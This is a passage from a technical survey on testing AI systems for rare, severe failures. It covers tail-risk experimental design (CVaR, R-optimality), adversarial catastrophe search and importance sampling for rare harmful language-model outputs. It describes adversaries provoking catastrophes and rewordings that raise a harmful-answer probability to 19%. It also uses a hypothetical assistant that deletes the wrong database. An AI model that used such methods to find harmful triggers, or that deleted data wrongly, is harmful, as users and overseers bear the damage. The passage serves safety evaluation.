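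Broadwater and Broadwater then asked which of the apparently safe prompts to run more times. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of each prompt and its first five results, then ranked the prompts with no observed failure by predicted risk. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. A simpler rule, which favors prompts similar in meaning to those that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen.

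This objective differs from minimizing the variance of an average, and it sends runs to prompts with no observed failures. It still depends on resemblance to known failures, so it would help little in finding a severe failure unlike any in the first five runs. Even for Qwen, three-quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top 10% of the ranking, and the authors caution that a low score does not show that a prompt is safe. The ranking also counts every failure equally, so a tester who cares about severity would have to multiply each prompt's predicted risk by the harm a failure on it could do.

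## Criteria built for tail risk and the worst case

Severity weights and quotas protect rare, severe failures by adjusting a rule designed for averages. Other criteria replace the average with a measure of the worst outcomes. These criteria can give rare situations many more queries, but most prioritize the largest uncertainty rather than the largest harm. A severe failure can therefore still get almost no tests if the statistical model assigns it low uncertainty.

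Criteria built for tail risk and the worst case are fairly new. *Risk-Adaptive Experimental Design for High-Consequence Systems*, a 2021 report from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that few researchers had designed experiments to study the tails of a distribution.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose 90 of 100 test runs cause no harm, eight cause 1 unit each, and two cause 50 units each. The average harm is 1.08 units over all the runs, 10.8 over the worst ten, and 50 over the worst two.

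The general definition starts from a level α, such as 0.95. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the smallest threshold that at least a fraction α of the outcomes do not exceed. For an outcome Z,

CVaR = VaR + (average of max(0, Z − VaR)) / (1 − α).

In the example with α = 0.95, the VaR is 1. Two of the 100 runs exceed it by 49 each, so the average excess across all 100 runs is 0.98. Dividing by 0.05 and adding 1 gives a CVaR of 20.6, which is also the average of the five worst runs. If those two runs had each caused 5,000 units of harm, the VaR would still be 1, but the CVaR would be about 2,000.

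At α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, it approaches the maximum.

### From the average to the worst prediction

*R-optimality*, which Kouri, Jakeman and Huerta proposed in 2022, minimizes the CVaR of the prediction variance across inputs. *A Bayesian approach to designing experiments that account for risk* (White, Jakeman and colleagues, 2023) describes this use of CVaR as a nonlinear interpolation between average and worst-case uncertainty. R-optimality equals I-optimality at α = 0 and approaches G-optimality as α approaches 1.

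In the example with one common and one rare feature, privileged operations make up 0.1% of traffic and receive a share r of the queries. The prediction variances are proportional to 1/(1 − r) for common requests and 1/r for privileged operations. As long as r is below one half, the worst 1% of traffic consists of all the privileged operations (0.1%) and some of the common requests (0.9%). R-optimality therefore minimizes

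0.001/r + 0.009/(1 − r).

The best shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.001 and 0.009, a ratio of one to three, so privileged operations get 25% of the queries. The table gives the results for other levels, with typical errors for 1,000 queries.

| Part of traffic averaged | Share for privileged operations | Typical error, privileged | Typical error, common |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (I-optimality) | 3.1% | 0.18σ | 0.032σ |
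| Worst 10% | 9.1% | 0.10σ | 0.033σ |
| Worst 5% | 12.5% | 0.09σ | 0.034σ |
| Worst 1% | 25% | 0.06σ | 0.037σ |
| Worst 0.1% | 50% | 0.045σ | 0.045σ |

The share reaches 50% once the criterion averages over the worst 0.2% of traffic or less. To protect a rare group, a developer therefore has to choose a level close to that group's share of traffic, which requires knowing roughly how rare the group is.

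White and colleagues used CVaR to choose where to put sensors to predict a simulated contaminant's concentration across an area. This lowered the largest prediction variance. In a second simulation, of a thermally activated battery, they compared the best sensor positions for a risk-neutral designer with those for a risk-averse one.

### Risk at three levels

Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, point out that a designer can be cautious about three different things. Their criterion combines them, working from the inside out:

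score = risk over data sets [ risk over predictions [ spread of each prediction ] ].

The innermost level measures how uncertain each prediction remains after the data arrive. The standard deviation weights errors in both directions equally. A designer who worries only about high values, such as a contaminant above its legal limit, can instead use a measure that gives the upper tail more weight. One option is CVaR minus the mean. Another is based on *entropic risk*, (1/λ) log(average of e^(λZ)), which Dong and colleagues used for rewards in tail-aware training.

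Even switching from the variance to the standard deviation changes the allocation. In the two-feature example, it would reduce the share for privileged operations from 3.1% to 1.0% under the plain average, and from 25% to 19% for the worst 1% of traffic.

The middle level combines the predictions into one number. The designer can use the average, the maximum, or a CVaR, which falls between the two, and can also weight each prediction by importance. R-optimality works at this level.

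At the outermost level, the designer can average over all the data sets that the experiment might produce or only over the worst, since some leave much more uncertainty than others. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this choice has no effect on linear predictions, because every data set leaves them with the same variance. It does affect nonlinear predictions and pass-or-fail tests.

### The sensor experiment

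Jakeman and colleagues tested the criterion on a simulated channel in which water carries a contaminant past three obstacles. The contaminant's distribution at its source is unknown, and the model describes it with ten parameters. The designer divides a measurement budget among 50 candidate sensor positions to predict the concentration at 20 points downstream.

The researchers compared five prediction-based designs with one that maximized expected information gain about the source. Designs that used CVaR averaged over the worst 10%. The researchers repeated each optimization on 30 resampled data sets to see whether the results depended on the particular simulated data.

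Every design put nearly all its budget on at most five sensors, but the sensors differed between designs. The prediction-based designs concentrated on two positions, one of which, just past the first obstacle, received up to 72% of the budget. The information-gain design put almost nothing there and 15–22% on each of four other positions. It favored positions that revealed a lot about the source, including features of the source that had little effect downstream.

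According to the abstract, the information-gain design was "statistically indistinguishable from a random allocation" when scored on prediction. The discussion of the results rates it higher, close to the best of the random designs. The two accounts don't fit together well, but in both, the information-gain design does clearly worse than the prediction-based ones.

The differences among the prediction-based designs were smaller. Using a design optimized for the wrong attitude to risk made the score up to 20–25% worse than the best achievable, but every prediction-based design still beat every random one. Most of the benefit therefore came from targeting the predictions, and a smaller part came from optimizing for the right attitude to risk.

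Even this result depended on how the contaminant spread. When the researchers made it spread out more instead of following narrow currents, the designs became more similar. In the most diffuse case, the information-gain design chose the same main sensor as the others, and its disadvantage became small.

In a separate test with ten candidate positions, they increased α gradually from 0 to 0.95. The best achievable score changed smoothly, but the allocation sometimes jumped from one set of positions to another. Several very different allocations had almost the same score, so a slight change in the preferred level of caution could move much of the budget to different positions.

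These percentages are weak evidence about language models. The channel follows known equations, its measurement noise is Gaussian, and the designer knows in advance which 20 locations matter. A tester of a language model has no equation linking one prompt's failure rate to another's, the results are often pass or fail, and the dangerous prompt may not be on any list. The method would also need changes, because it currently assumes Gaussian noise, and its estimates scale poorly beyond about 100 candidates when measurements are very noisy. The information-gain design's poor result has a more general cause, since Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same fault in image classification.

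### Uncertain, harmful or unlucky

"Tail risk" can refer to the predictions with the most uncertainty, the outcomes with the most harm, or the data sets that give the tester the least information. Guarding against one does not guard against the others.

R-optimality guards against the first. In the two-feature example, it favors privileged operations because the noise is the same everywhere, so a group with few queries has a large variance. With pass-or-fail results, the estimated rate of a rare failure can have a low variance after very few tests. After 100 ordinary runs with five failures and 100 privileged runs with none, the variance of the estimated failure rate is about ten times as large for ordinary requests. The 1% of traffic with the highest variance then consists entirely of ordinary requests, as does the top 50%. A rule that minimized this CVaR would run nearly 900 more ordinary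 tests before its first additional privileged one.

In the long run, the rule would allocate about 21 of every 10,000 tests to privileged operations, compared with about 15 under I-optimality. Targeting the tail of uncertainty instead of the average barely helps, even though each privileged failure does 10 million times as much harm as an ordinary one.

One remedy is to stop relying on the estimated variance. Huan and colleagues describe *minimax* designs, which are optimized for whichever parameter value is hardest to estimate. A failure rate has the largest variance when it is 50%, so a minimax rule that assumed this rate for both groups would give each of them half of the tests, regardless of earlier results. But it would keep splitting the tests equally even after thousands of them had shown how different the groups were.

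The more direct remedy is to predict harm instead of the failure rate, which multiplies the uncertainty about each group by its severity. After the same 200 runs, the standard deviation is about 0.02 harm units for an ordinary request and about 70,000 for a privileged operation, so R-optimality would immediately select privileged operations.

CVaR can still miss rare harms when it is estimated from a sample. For the assistant in the table of expected harm, the worst 1% of requests cause an average of 102 units of harm each, and privileged failures account for about 98% of this. But a random sample of one million requests has a 90% chance of containing no privileged failure. The CVaR calculated from a sample without one would be about 1.9 instead of 102, because it includes only the outcomes that were observed.

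### Penalizing unpredictable experiments

The third kind of tail concerns bad luck in the experiment itself. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, address it by choosing the design that maximizes

average information gain − λ × (variance of the information gain).

The user sets λ, and a larger value means more caution. In one simulation, a single sensor has to locate a source of contamination in a square room. A corner gives the most information on average but very little if the source is near the opposite corner. As λ increases, the best position moves to the middle of a wall and then toward the center of the room. This reduces the average information modestly and its variance a great deal. The researchers also simulated 3,000 source locations and examined the five least informative results for each design. The cautious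 design narrowed down the location better in these cases.

A variance penalty also penalizes unusually good results. Suppose one experiment always yields 1 bit of information, while another yields 1 bit or 3 bits with equal probability. The second is never worse, but its average is 2 and its variance is 1, so with λ = 2 it scores 0, while the first scores 1. Shen and Huan acknowledge that their criterion is not a *coherent* risk measure, a class that includes CVaR. They chose it because it is easier to calculate.

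This flaw is serious for rare failures because testing for one nearly always yields almost no information and occasionally yields a lot. The table shows the next test of each kind after the same 200 runs, using the standard prior from earlier and λ = 1, with information in bits.

| Next test | Information if it passes | Information if it fails | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
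| Ordinary | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 0.0069 | 0.0007 | 0.0062 |
| Privileged | 0.00004 | 1.05 | 0.0052 | 0.0054 | −0.0002 |

Without the penalty, the privileged test is worth three-quarters as much as the ordinary one, but adding the penalty makes it score slightly worse than running no test.

The outermost level of the three-level criterion can have the same effect. The standard deviation of the estimated privileged failure rate is now 0.0069. One more test would lower it slightly if the operation passed but raise it to 0.0119 if the operation failed. Averaged over the worst 1% of possible results, the standard deviation after the test would be 0.0093, so a designer minimizing this average would choose not to run the test. Finding a failure makes the rate less certain, and a criterion that penalizes only uncertainty therefore treats the finding as a bad outcome. Caution at this level can serve a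 tester looking for severe failures worse than no caution at all.

### Catastrophe as a separate constraint

All of these criteria put ordinary and catastrophic outcomes on a single scale. A 2016 approach called *learning with catastrophes* separates them. It judges a training method by both the probability that the trained system ever causes a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if it does not, so a high reward cannot make up for a high probability of catastrophe.

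The approach relies on a judge, called an *oracle*, who can decide whether any record of a system's observations and actions is catastrophic. Because the record need not come from real use, testers can invent a situation, run the system in it and ask the oracle about the result. This lets them test rare situations repeatedly without waiting for them to occur in real use.

Before each real episode, a developer with unlimited queries could search every possible situation for one in which the system behaves catastrophically. If the search found one, the developer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner would eventually stop making catastrophic mistakes.

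Since nobody can search every situation, a second AI system, the adversary, proposes situations to test. If it cannot provoke a catastrophe in a fixed number of attempts, the real episode goes ahead. Three thousand failed attempts show with 95% confidence that the adversary succeeds less than once in 1,000 tries, but they provide no evidence about triggers it would never propose.

The approach also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every situation. This would be false if the environment could do anything and the oracle judged only the outcome, because some environments would end in disaster whatever the system did. The oracle must therefore judge the system's decisions, or the developer must limit which situations count. A capable system might also take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, so the oracle may need AI assistance.

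#### Guessing where the catastrophes are

A result about *bandit problems* shows how much a good guess can help. In these problems, a learner repeatedly tries several options and observes their payoffs. Here the options are K candidate policies. Each earns a reward of at most b, and a catastrophe carries a penalty of 1/τ, where τ is the tolerated risk. If τ is one in a million, the penalty is a million units. The learner wants a policy within ε of the best, with probability at most δ of choosing wrongly.

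A standard algorithm that samples situations as they arise in use needs a number of trials proportional to

K(b + 1/τ)² log(1/δ)/ε².

The term 1/τ appears because payoffs can range from b down to −1/τ, and a wide range of payoffs takes many trials to average.

The alternative is to measure rewards on ordinary situations and look for catastrophes in situations drawn from a guessed *risk distribution*, which concentrates on the places where the tester expects them. The learner multiplies each catastrophe's cost by how often the situation arises in use, divided by how often the guess selects it. It also caps the resulting penalty at a(b + ε), where a measures the quality of the guess. The number of trials is then proportional to

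K(b + a(b + ε))² log(1/δ)/ε².

The formula no longer includes the tolerated risk. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 10 and τ = one in a million, the squared term falls from about a trillion to 144.

The cap still excludes dangerous policies, because it is high enough that a policy with too much risk loses at least b + ε in expectation, which no reward can offset. Any policy within ε of the best on the capped measure therefore has a probability of catastrophe below τ(b + ε), or about 1.1 in a million in this example.

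The trillion exaggerates the saving, because the standard bound is probably loose. A tester who only has to confirm that a policy is safe can run it repeatedly, and by the 3/n rule about three million clean trials would be enough. The proof also needs several strong assumptions:

- The learner knows how often each situation arises in use.
- At least one candidate policy never causes a catastrophe.
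- Catastrophes do no damage during the trials, for example because they happen in a simulation that the system cannot escape.
- For every policy, the guess gives each dangerous situation at least 1/a of its true share of that policy's catastrophes.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose all of a policy's catastrophes come from the unusual database name, which appears in one of every 10,000 privileged operations. A tester who guesses only that the danger lies among privileged operations has a = 10,000 and a squared term of about 120 million, which is still about 8,000 times smaller than the trillion without a guess. A tester who lists 100 odd ways of writing a name, including the right one, has a = 100 and a squared term of about 12,000. If the list omits the right one, no value of a satisfies the assumption and the guarantee no longer holds.

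### Objections to worst-case criteria

Critics of worst-case rules argue that they can use the whole query budget on cases that hardly matter or cannot occur. Suppose a model has one common feature and 20 rare ones, each appearing in one request per million. G-optimality gives the 20 rare features 95% of the queries, and would do so even if those requests never occurred, as long as they were in its domain. Worst-case rules over parameters can also have no solution. On the log-odds scale, the variance of an estimated failure rate grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so a minimax rule works only if someone sets a lowest possible rate.

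This objection applies much less to CVaR, which takes frequency into account. For the worst 1% of traffic, R-optimality gives the same 20 features about 17% of the queries in total, and a request that never occurs gets none. However, this protection depends on how accurate the estimated frequencies are. An attacker can make a rare request common, and a developer who recorded its frequency as zero will have no queries on it.

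Another objection is that someone has to decide what counts as severe and how cautious to be. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) choose the medical treatment with the best worst-case result when a measurement, such as a patient's cholesterol, can vary within a range. A clinician has to supply that range. They prove that widening the range can never improve the worst case, so a range that is too narrow can make a decision look safer than it is.

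The standard criteria also involve this choice, since maximizing information gain amounts to choosing log loss. The choice doesn't always have to be precise. Severity-weighted Neyman allocation still gave privileged operations about 7,700 of 10,000 tests when their assumed severity was a hundred times too low. If people disagree, Jakeman and colleagues recommend computing the best design for each preference and checking how badly it does under the others. In their experiment this required no new simulations, because all the designs used the same stored samples. Learning with catastrophes requires only a yes-or-no judgment on each record, but someone still has to decide what counts as catastrophic.

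The last objection is that protecting the tail worsens average performance. This is true by definition when the comparison is with the design that has the best possible average performance. In the two-feature example, R-optimality for the worst 1% of traffic raises average prediction variance by 26%, and the even split raises it by 88%.

Less extreme settings raise the average variance much less. For the worst 10% of traffic, the increase is only 4%, while the variance for privileged operations falls by two-thirds. *Risk mitigation in model-based experiment design* treats the conflict as a two-objective optimization, with a CVaR criterion and an average-information criterion, instead of choosing one in advance. The average can even improve if conditions in use differ from those the designer assumed. In 5,000 simulated cases with altered inputs, Harikumar and colleagues' rule led to better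 decisions than five alternatives in the worst cases, in the worst 10% and on average.

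## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A variance-minimizing rule can devote every query to severe failures when the tester is estimating the probability of those failures and can choose tests in which they occur. The main technique, *importance sampling*, draws tests from a proposal distribution, which is altered to make failures common. It then reweights the results to recover the true failure probability.

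### The proposal with zero variance

Let p(y) be the probability of outcome y in real use, where an outcome may be a request, an answer or a whole run of an agent. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(y) over all the outcomes that are failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by the proposal distribution q(y) doesn't change the sum:

μ = sum over failures of q(y) × p(y)/q(y).

A tester can therefore draw outcomes from q, score each failure as p(y)/q(y) and each pass as 0, and average the scores. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the outcome's *weight*. A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely has a weight of one-thousandth. The average is unbiased if q gives every possible failure some chance of being drawn. With N draws, its variance is

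(1/N) × [sum over failures of p(y)²/q(y) − μ²].

The ideal proposal sets q(y) = p(y)/μ for failures and zero for everything else. Every draw is then a failure with a weight of exactly μ, so a single draw gives μ exactly and the variance is zero. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing μ, but a practical one should approximate it by producing many failures in the same relative proportions as under p.

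To estimate expected harm instead, the ideal proposal draws each failure in proportion to p(y) times its severity. This table shows how it would divide the draws for the hypothetical assistant in the expected-harm table.

| Quantity to estimate | Ordinary failures | Tool failures | Privileged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 97.8% | 2.2% | 2 in a million |
| Expected harm per request | 4.3% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
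| Failure rate of privileged operations | 0 | 0 | 100% |

All three rows minimize variance, but privileged failures get almost none of the draws in the first row and all of them in the last. The choice of the quantity whose variance is minimized therefore matters far more than the use of variance itself.

A tester can often choose the request but not the answer. If request x fails with probability f(x), and each draw is a single run, the best proposal distribution is proportional to p(x)√f(x). For rare failures, this is almost the same as Neyman allocation applied to individual requests. If every privileged operation has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of failing, sampling by this formula means drawing them at random, which saves no runs. If all the failures share one trigger, it means testing only requests that contain the trigger. Importance sampling over inputs therefore helps only if the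 tester can predict which inputs will fail. For rare outputs, the tester has to change the probabilities of the model's answers.

### A good proposal and a bad one

Suppose the assistant fails on privileged operations whenever a database name has an unusual format, which happens in 9 of every 100,000 operations, and whenever the name is very long, which happens in 1 of every 100,000. The total failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the tester can run at most 1,000 tests.

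A good proposal makes half of the tests failures and keeps the natural ratio of nine failures involving unusual formats to one involving a long name. A bad proposal also makes half of the tests failures, but nearly all of them involve long names, and each test has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unusual format.

| | Direct sampling | Good proposal | Bad proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
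| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | 0.1 | 500 | 500 |
| Most likely estimate | 0 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Relative error apparent from the results | none | 3% | 3% |
| True relative error | 316% | 3% | 2,850% |

In 99.9% of batches, the bad proposal draws no unusual format, and the estimate is ten times too low. It still looks precise because all the observed failures have the same weight. In the remaining 0.1%, an unusual format appears with a weight of 90, and the estimate jumps to about 9%, which is 900 times too high. These rare overestimates make the estimator unbiased, but a tester who runs one batch will almost always get the underestimate.

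A formula from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separates the two sources of error. The squared relative error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the share of draws that fail and χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of failures departs from the natural mix. Both proposals have r = 0.5. The good one has a χ² of 0, and the bad one has a χ² of about 405,000.

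### From simulated robots to language models

Uesato and colleagues applied these ideas to trained agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). Their agents controlled a simulated humanoid and car, and failed too rarely for a tester to learn which starting conditions were dangerous. The researchers therefore trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of each agent and used it to choose starting conditions for the final version. With this method, they found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

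Wu and Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center studied this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The center argues that tail risk is worth estimating because training for good average performance can leave a small probability of disaster, which a change in the inputs can make much larger. Searching for failures may not be enough, because testers may be unable to construct the input that triggers one. An estimate based on the model's internal workings might still reveal the risk.

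They compared both approaches on small models, estimating how often a random input would make a given *token* (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice. One approach searched for inputs that produced the token and reweighted them. The other split the model's internal state for each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations. Searching gave better estimates overall, and both beat direct sampling.

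### Changing the probabilities of answers

Later work estimates the probability of a rare answer to a fixed request. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They use a tenth of the requests to estimate which altered copy comes closest to the ideal proposal distribution, then use that copy for all the requests.

An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for each of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model gives every token in a 100-token answer 5% more probability than the altered copy does, the answer's weight is about 131.

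Yang and colleagues train the altered copy specifically for estimation. The training objective rewards making the event more likely and penalizes departures from the original model, with a larger penalty when the weights become too uneven. The method needs a training signal that points toward the rare event, but no examples of it.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use altered models differently in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They start with a model trained to write secure code and construct a series of altered versions in which insecure code becomes steadily more common. Over part of this series, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line. They collect 1,024 judged answers from one version, estimate the line's slope from the token probabilities of the failures, and extend the line back to the original model to estimate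 its failure rate.

Suppose 12% of answers fail at a point 5.5 steps from the original model, and the slope is 1.6 per step. The estimated failure rate is then 0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.6), or about 1 in 55,000. A 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

### Splitting

*Splitting methods* reach a rare event in stages, as Broniatowski and Miranda proposed for testing materials. If one run in ten passes each of four stages, 1,000 independent tests per stage would estimate the overall probability of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of about 19%, compared with 158% for 4,000 tests sampled directly. In practice, testers create the samples for later stages by varying earlier ones, so the samples aren't independent and the error is larger.

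Eshra and colleagues use splitting to estimate how often randomly generated prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 492 tokens. Variations on the prompts behind those answers raised the cutoff to 1,022 tokens and then to 2,243. At the last stage, 23.3% of answers reached the target of 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 runs. The same number of runs with direct sampling would have produced fewer than one such answer on average. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on models whose internals are private.

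In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copy some answers and drop others while the model is still writing them. Suppose 1,000 partial answers each start with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look likely to become harmful. The method might make 500 copies from those ten, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keep 500 of the other 990, each with a weight of 0.00198. The original model then continues all 1,000. Each group's total weight stays the same, so poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

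Both methods need some sign of progress toward the failure. Answer length provides one because a 2,000-token answer is partway to 6,000. An agent may delete the wrong database without showing any such sign beforehand.

### Results so far

| Study | Rare behavior | Lowest probability estimated in the main tests | Tests used | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | about 1 in 10,000 | 500–1,000 per request | Matched direct sampling with 10–20 times fewer tests |
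| Yang and colleagues | Chosen tokens appearing in an answer | 1 in a billion | about 1,100 for events near 1 in 30 million, plus training | 95% of estimates within a factor of ten |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | a few in 100,000 | 1,024 judged answers per batch, plus unjudged ones | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories | 1 in 80,000 | 14,336 | Typical error of about 160%, against 240% for direct sampling |
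| Eshra and colleagues | Overlong or repetitive answers | about 1 in 4,000 | 200–3,700 | Averages agreed with direct sampling in all four comparisons |

Angell and colleagues' results are least certain for the lowest failure probabilities. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct runs per request, which produce only one failure on average when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. They also left out requests with no failures in those runs, so the comparison excludes many of the rarest cases.

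Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for very rare events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, so each run provides information about a token even if the token never appears. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million runs to match 1,100 runs from their proposal distribution. They report that direct sampling would have taken more than 800 times as much computation as their method, even with the proposal's training included. For a more common event, with a probability of 1 in 390, training made their method take about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling. The events were harmless, and the researchers knew exactly which tokens to make more likely. Real failures may not provide such a clear signal.

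The evidence for weighted ensemble sampling is more modest. On the toxic stories, it needed about half as many tests as direct sampling when the grouping was good, but more than five times as many when the grouping was random. The average of 40 runs came within 1–4% of the reference value for the best groupings, but this was partly luck, because such an average has a typical error of about 25% and the reference value came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million. In the same test, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method varied more than direct sampling estimates would have, so the savings reported for one task may not carry over to another.

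Eshra and colleagues did not check their lowest estimates by direct sampling. They found that generating random prompts differently could change an estimate by up to a factor of 100, and they warn against reading their figures as failure rates in real use.

All these methods depend on a scorer to recognize failures. If the scorer wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a failure with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 will seem about 11 times as common as it is, even with unlimited tests.

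### Forecasting to deployment scale

A failure probability for one request doesn't show what will happen across billions of requests. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The rewordings weren't meant to get around the tested models' safeguards, but some changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

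Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest failure probability among requests in a large deployment from the highest ones in a small test. They convert each request's failure probability P to a score, −log(−log P). Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, they expect the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score to decrease linearly as that score increases, once scores are high enough. They fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it.

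Suppose that, of 1,000 requests, ten have failure probabilities above one in a million (10⁻⁶) and one has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the share of requests falls tenfold. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold drop, the worst of 10,000 requests would fail about once in 460 tries, the worst of 100,000 about once in 60, and the worst of a million about once in 15.

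Jones and colleagues' forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Sampling enough answers to measure each failure probability took a lot of compute, so they often used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead. Angell and colleagues replaced that probability with importance sampling estimates. They predicted the worst cases in 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, a much smaller extrapolation than Jones and colleagues made. Their test was also easier because a random split can put rewordings of the same request on both sides.

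Such a forecast assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the tests and that the most extreme requests follow the observed trend. A trigger that appears once in ten million requests and raises the failure probability from nearly zero to one would break that trend, and a small test would not reveal it.

### Scoring the estimates

Estimates of very small probabilities can be wrong by factors of ten or more, so comparing methods requires deciding which errors are worse. One common measure, Itakura–Saito loss, equals q/e − log(q/e) − 1 for a true probability q and an estimate e. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the measure can't be used to compare methods that sometimes find no failures.

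Parulekar and Liu add a small constant that keeps the loss finite and a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Their loss is still *proper*, meaning that an estimator's expected loss is lowest when it reports its actual best estimate. They use this loss to reassess Wu and Hilton's methods alongside a new splitting method that works on a model's internal state.

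When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and about tied for best on the third. When underestimates counted more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias, but one with many false alarms to investigate might not.

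The search methods often found no input that triggered the rarest events, so they estimated the probability of those events as zero. Wu and Hilton corrected for this with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

Yang and colleagues found another problem with scoring estimates by their average squared error, which can depend on huge overestimates too rare to appear in a typical set of trials, as with the bad proposal above. They instead report the error that 95% of estimates stay within, measured in factors of ten.

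### Confident estimates that are far too low

A proposal has *under-coverage* when it rarely produces some of the failures that occur in real use. Reichherzer and colleagues measured the effect on longer coding tasks, where a program can be insecure in several ways. On one task, the true failure rate was about 1 in 8,000. Reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low (95% interval 50 to 120). A second version, which chose its proposal using judged answers, gave an estimate 63 times too low. None of the insecure programs in the direct sample had appeared among the failures used for reweighting.

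Extending the line from the same batch gave an estimate only 31% too high. This method can do better under such conditions because it uses the trend in the failure rate and doesn't need to observe every kind of failure. But its estimate was about eight times too low on another task, and five times too high on the first task for a version of the model from earlier in training. When the altered model reproduced nearly all the failures, one of the reweighting methods was the most accurate in every case.

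A tester can't detect under-coverage from the results, because the failures that would reveal it are missing from the sample. Yang and colleagues explain that a batch can have very even weights while the true χ² is arbitrarily large. Their training penalty discourages concentration on a few kinds of failure, but it can't recover a kind that is absent from the training signal.

Changing the definition of failure can also create under-coverage. Liu and colleagues took samples drawn for one definition of a toxic story and reused them for broader ones. Under the broadest definition, the two importance sampling methods they tested underestimated the probability by 58% and 61%. On average over repeated runs, most versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2%, because the original model had written all the text.

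Drawing a share of tests at random from real use is only a partial safeguard here too. If half of the draws in the two-trigger example came from ordinary privileged operations and half were long names, no weight could exceed 2. The true relative error would fall from 2,850% to about 420%, not far above the 316% for direct sampling. But a batch of 1,000 draws would still have a 96% chance of missing the unusual formats, so the most likely estimate would still be about ten times too low.

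Comparing two methods that make different assumptions can also help. On Reichherzer and colleagues' first task, the two estimates from the same batch differed by a factor of 100. A tester who saw that gap would have had reason to distrust the narrow interval around the lower estimate.

### Finding, estimating and removing failures

The best queries for finding a failure are often poor for estimating its probability or training it away. To find a failure, a tester can use debug testing, which targets likely faults, and stop after the first failure. Long database names are ideal for this because the assistant fails on every one, and the tester doesn't need to know how common they are.

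Estimating the probability of failure requires a sample that includes every important kind of failure, in known proportion to how often each occurs. Testing only long names would account for only a tenth of the failures. More failures of a known kind make the estimate more precise, though they would add little to a search for new kinds.

Training needs varied examples of failures, with more attention to the most harmful ones, and enough ordinary cases to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. The examples don't have to appear at their natural frequencies. Dong and colleagues, for example, deliberately made hazards more common during training. The prompts that Eshra and colleagues collect at each stage of splitting could serve as training examples or as tests to repeat after each change to the model.

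Using one set of queries for all three purposes can hide remaining failures. Suppose a developer finds the problem with long names, trains the assistant to handle them, and then runs the bad proposal again. The estimated failure rate will almost certainly fall from 1 in 100,000 to zero, but the true rate will fall only from 10 to 9 in 100,000, because the assistant still deletes the wrong database whenever a name has an unusual format.
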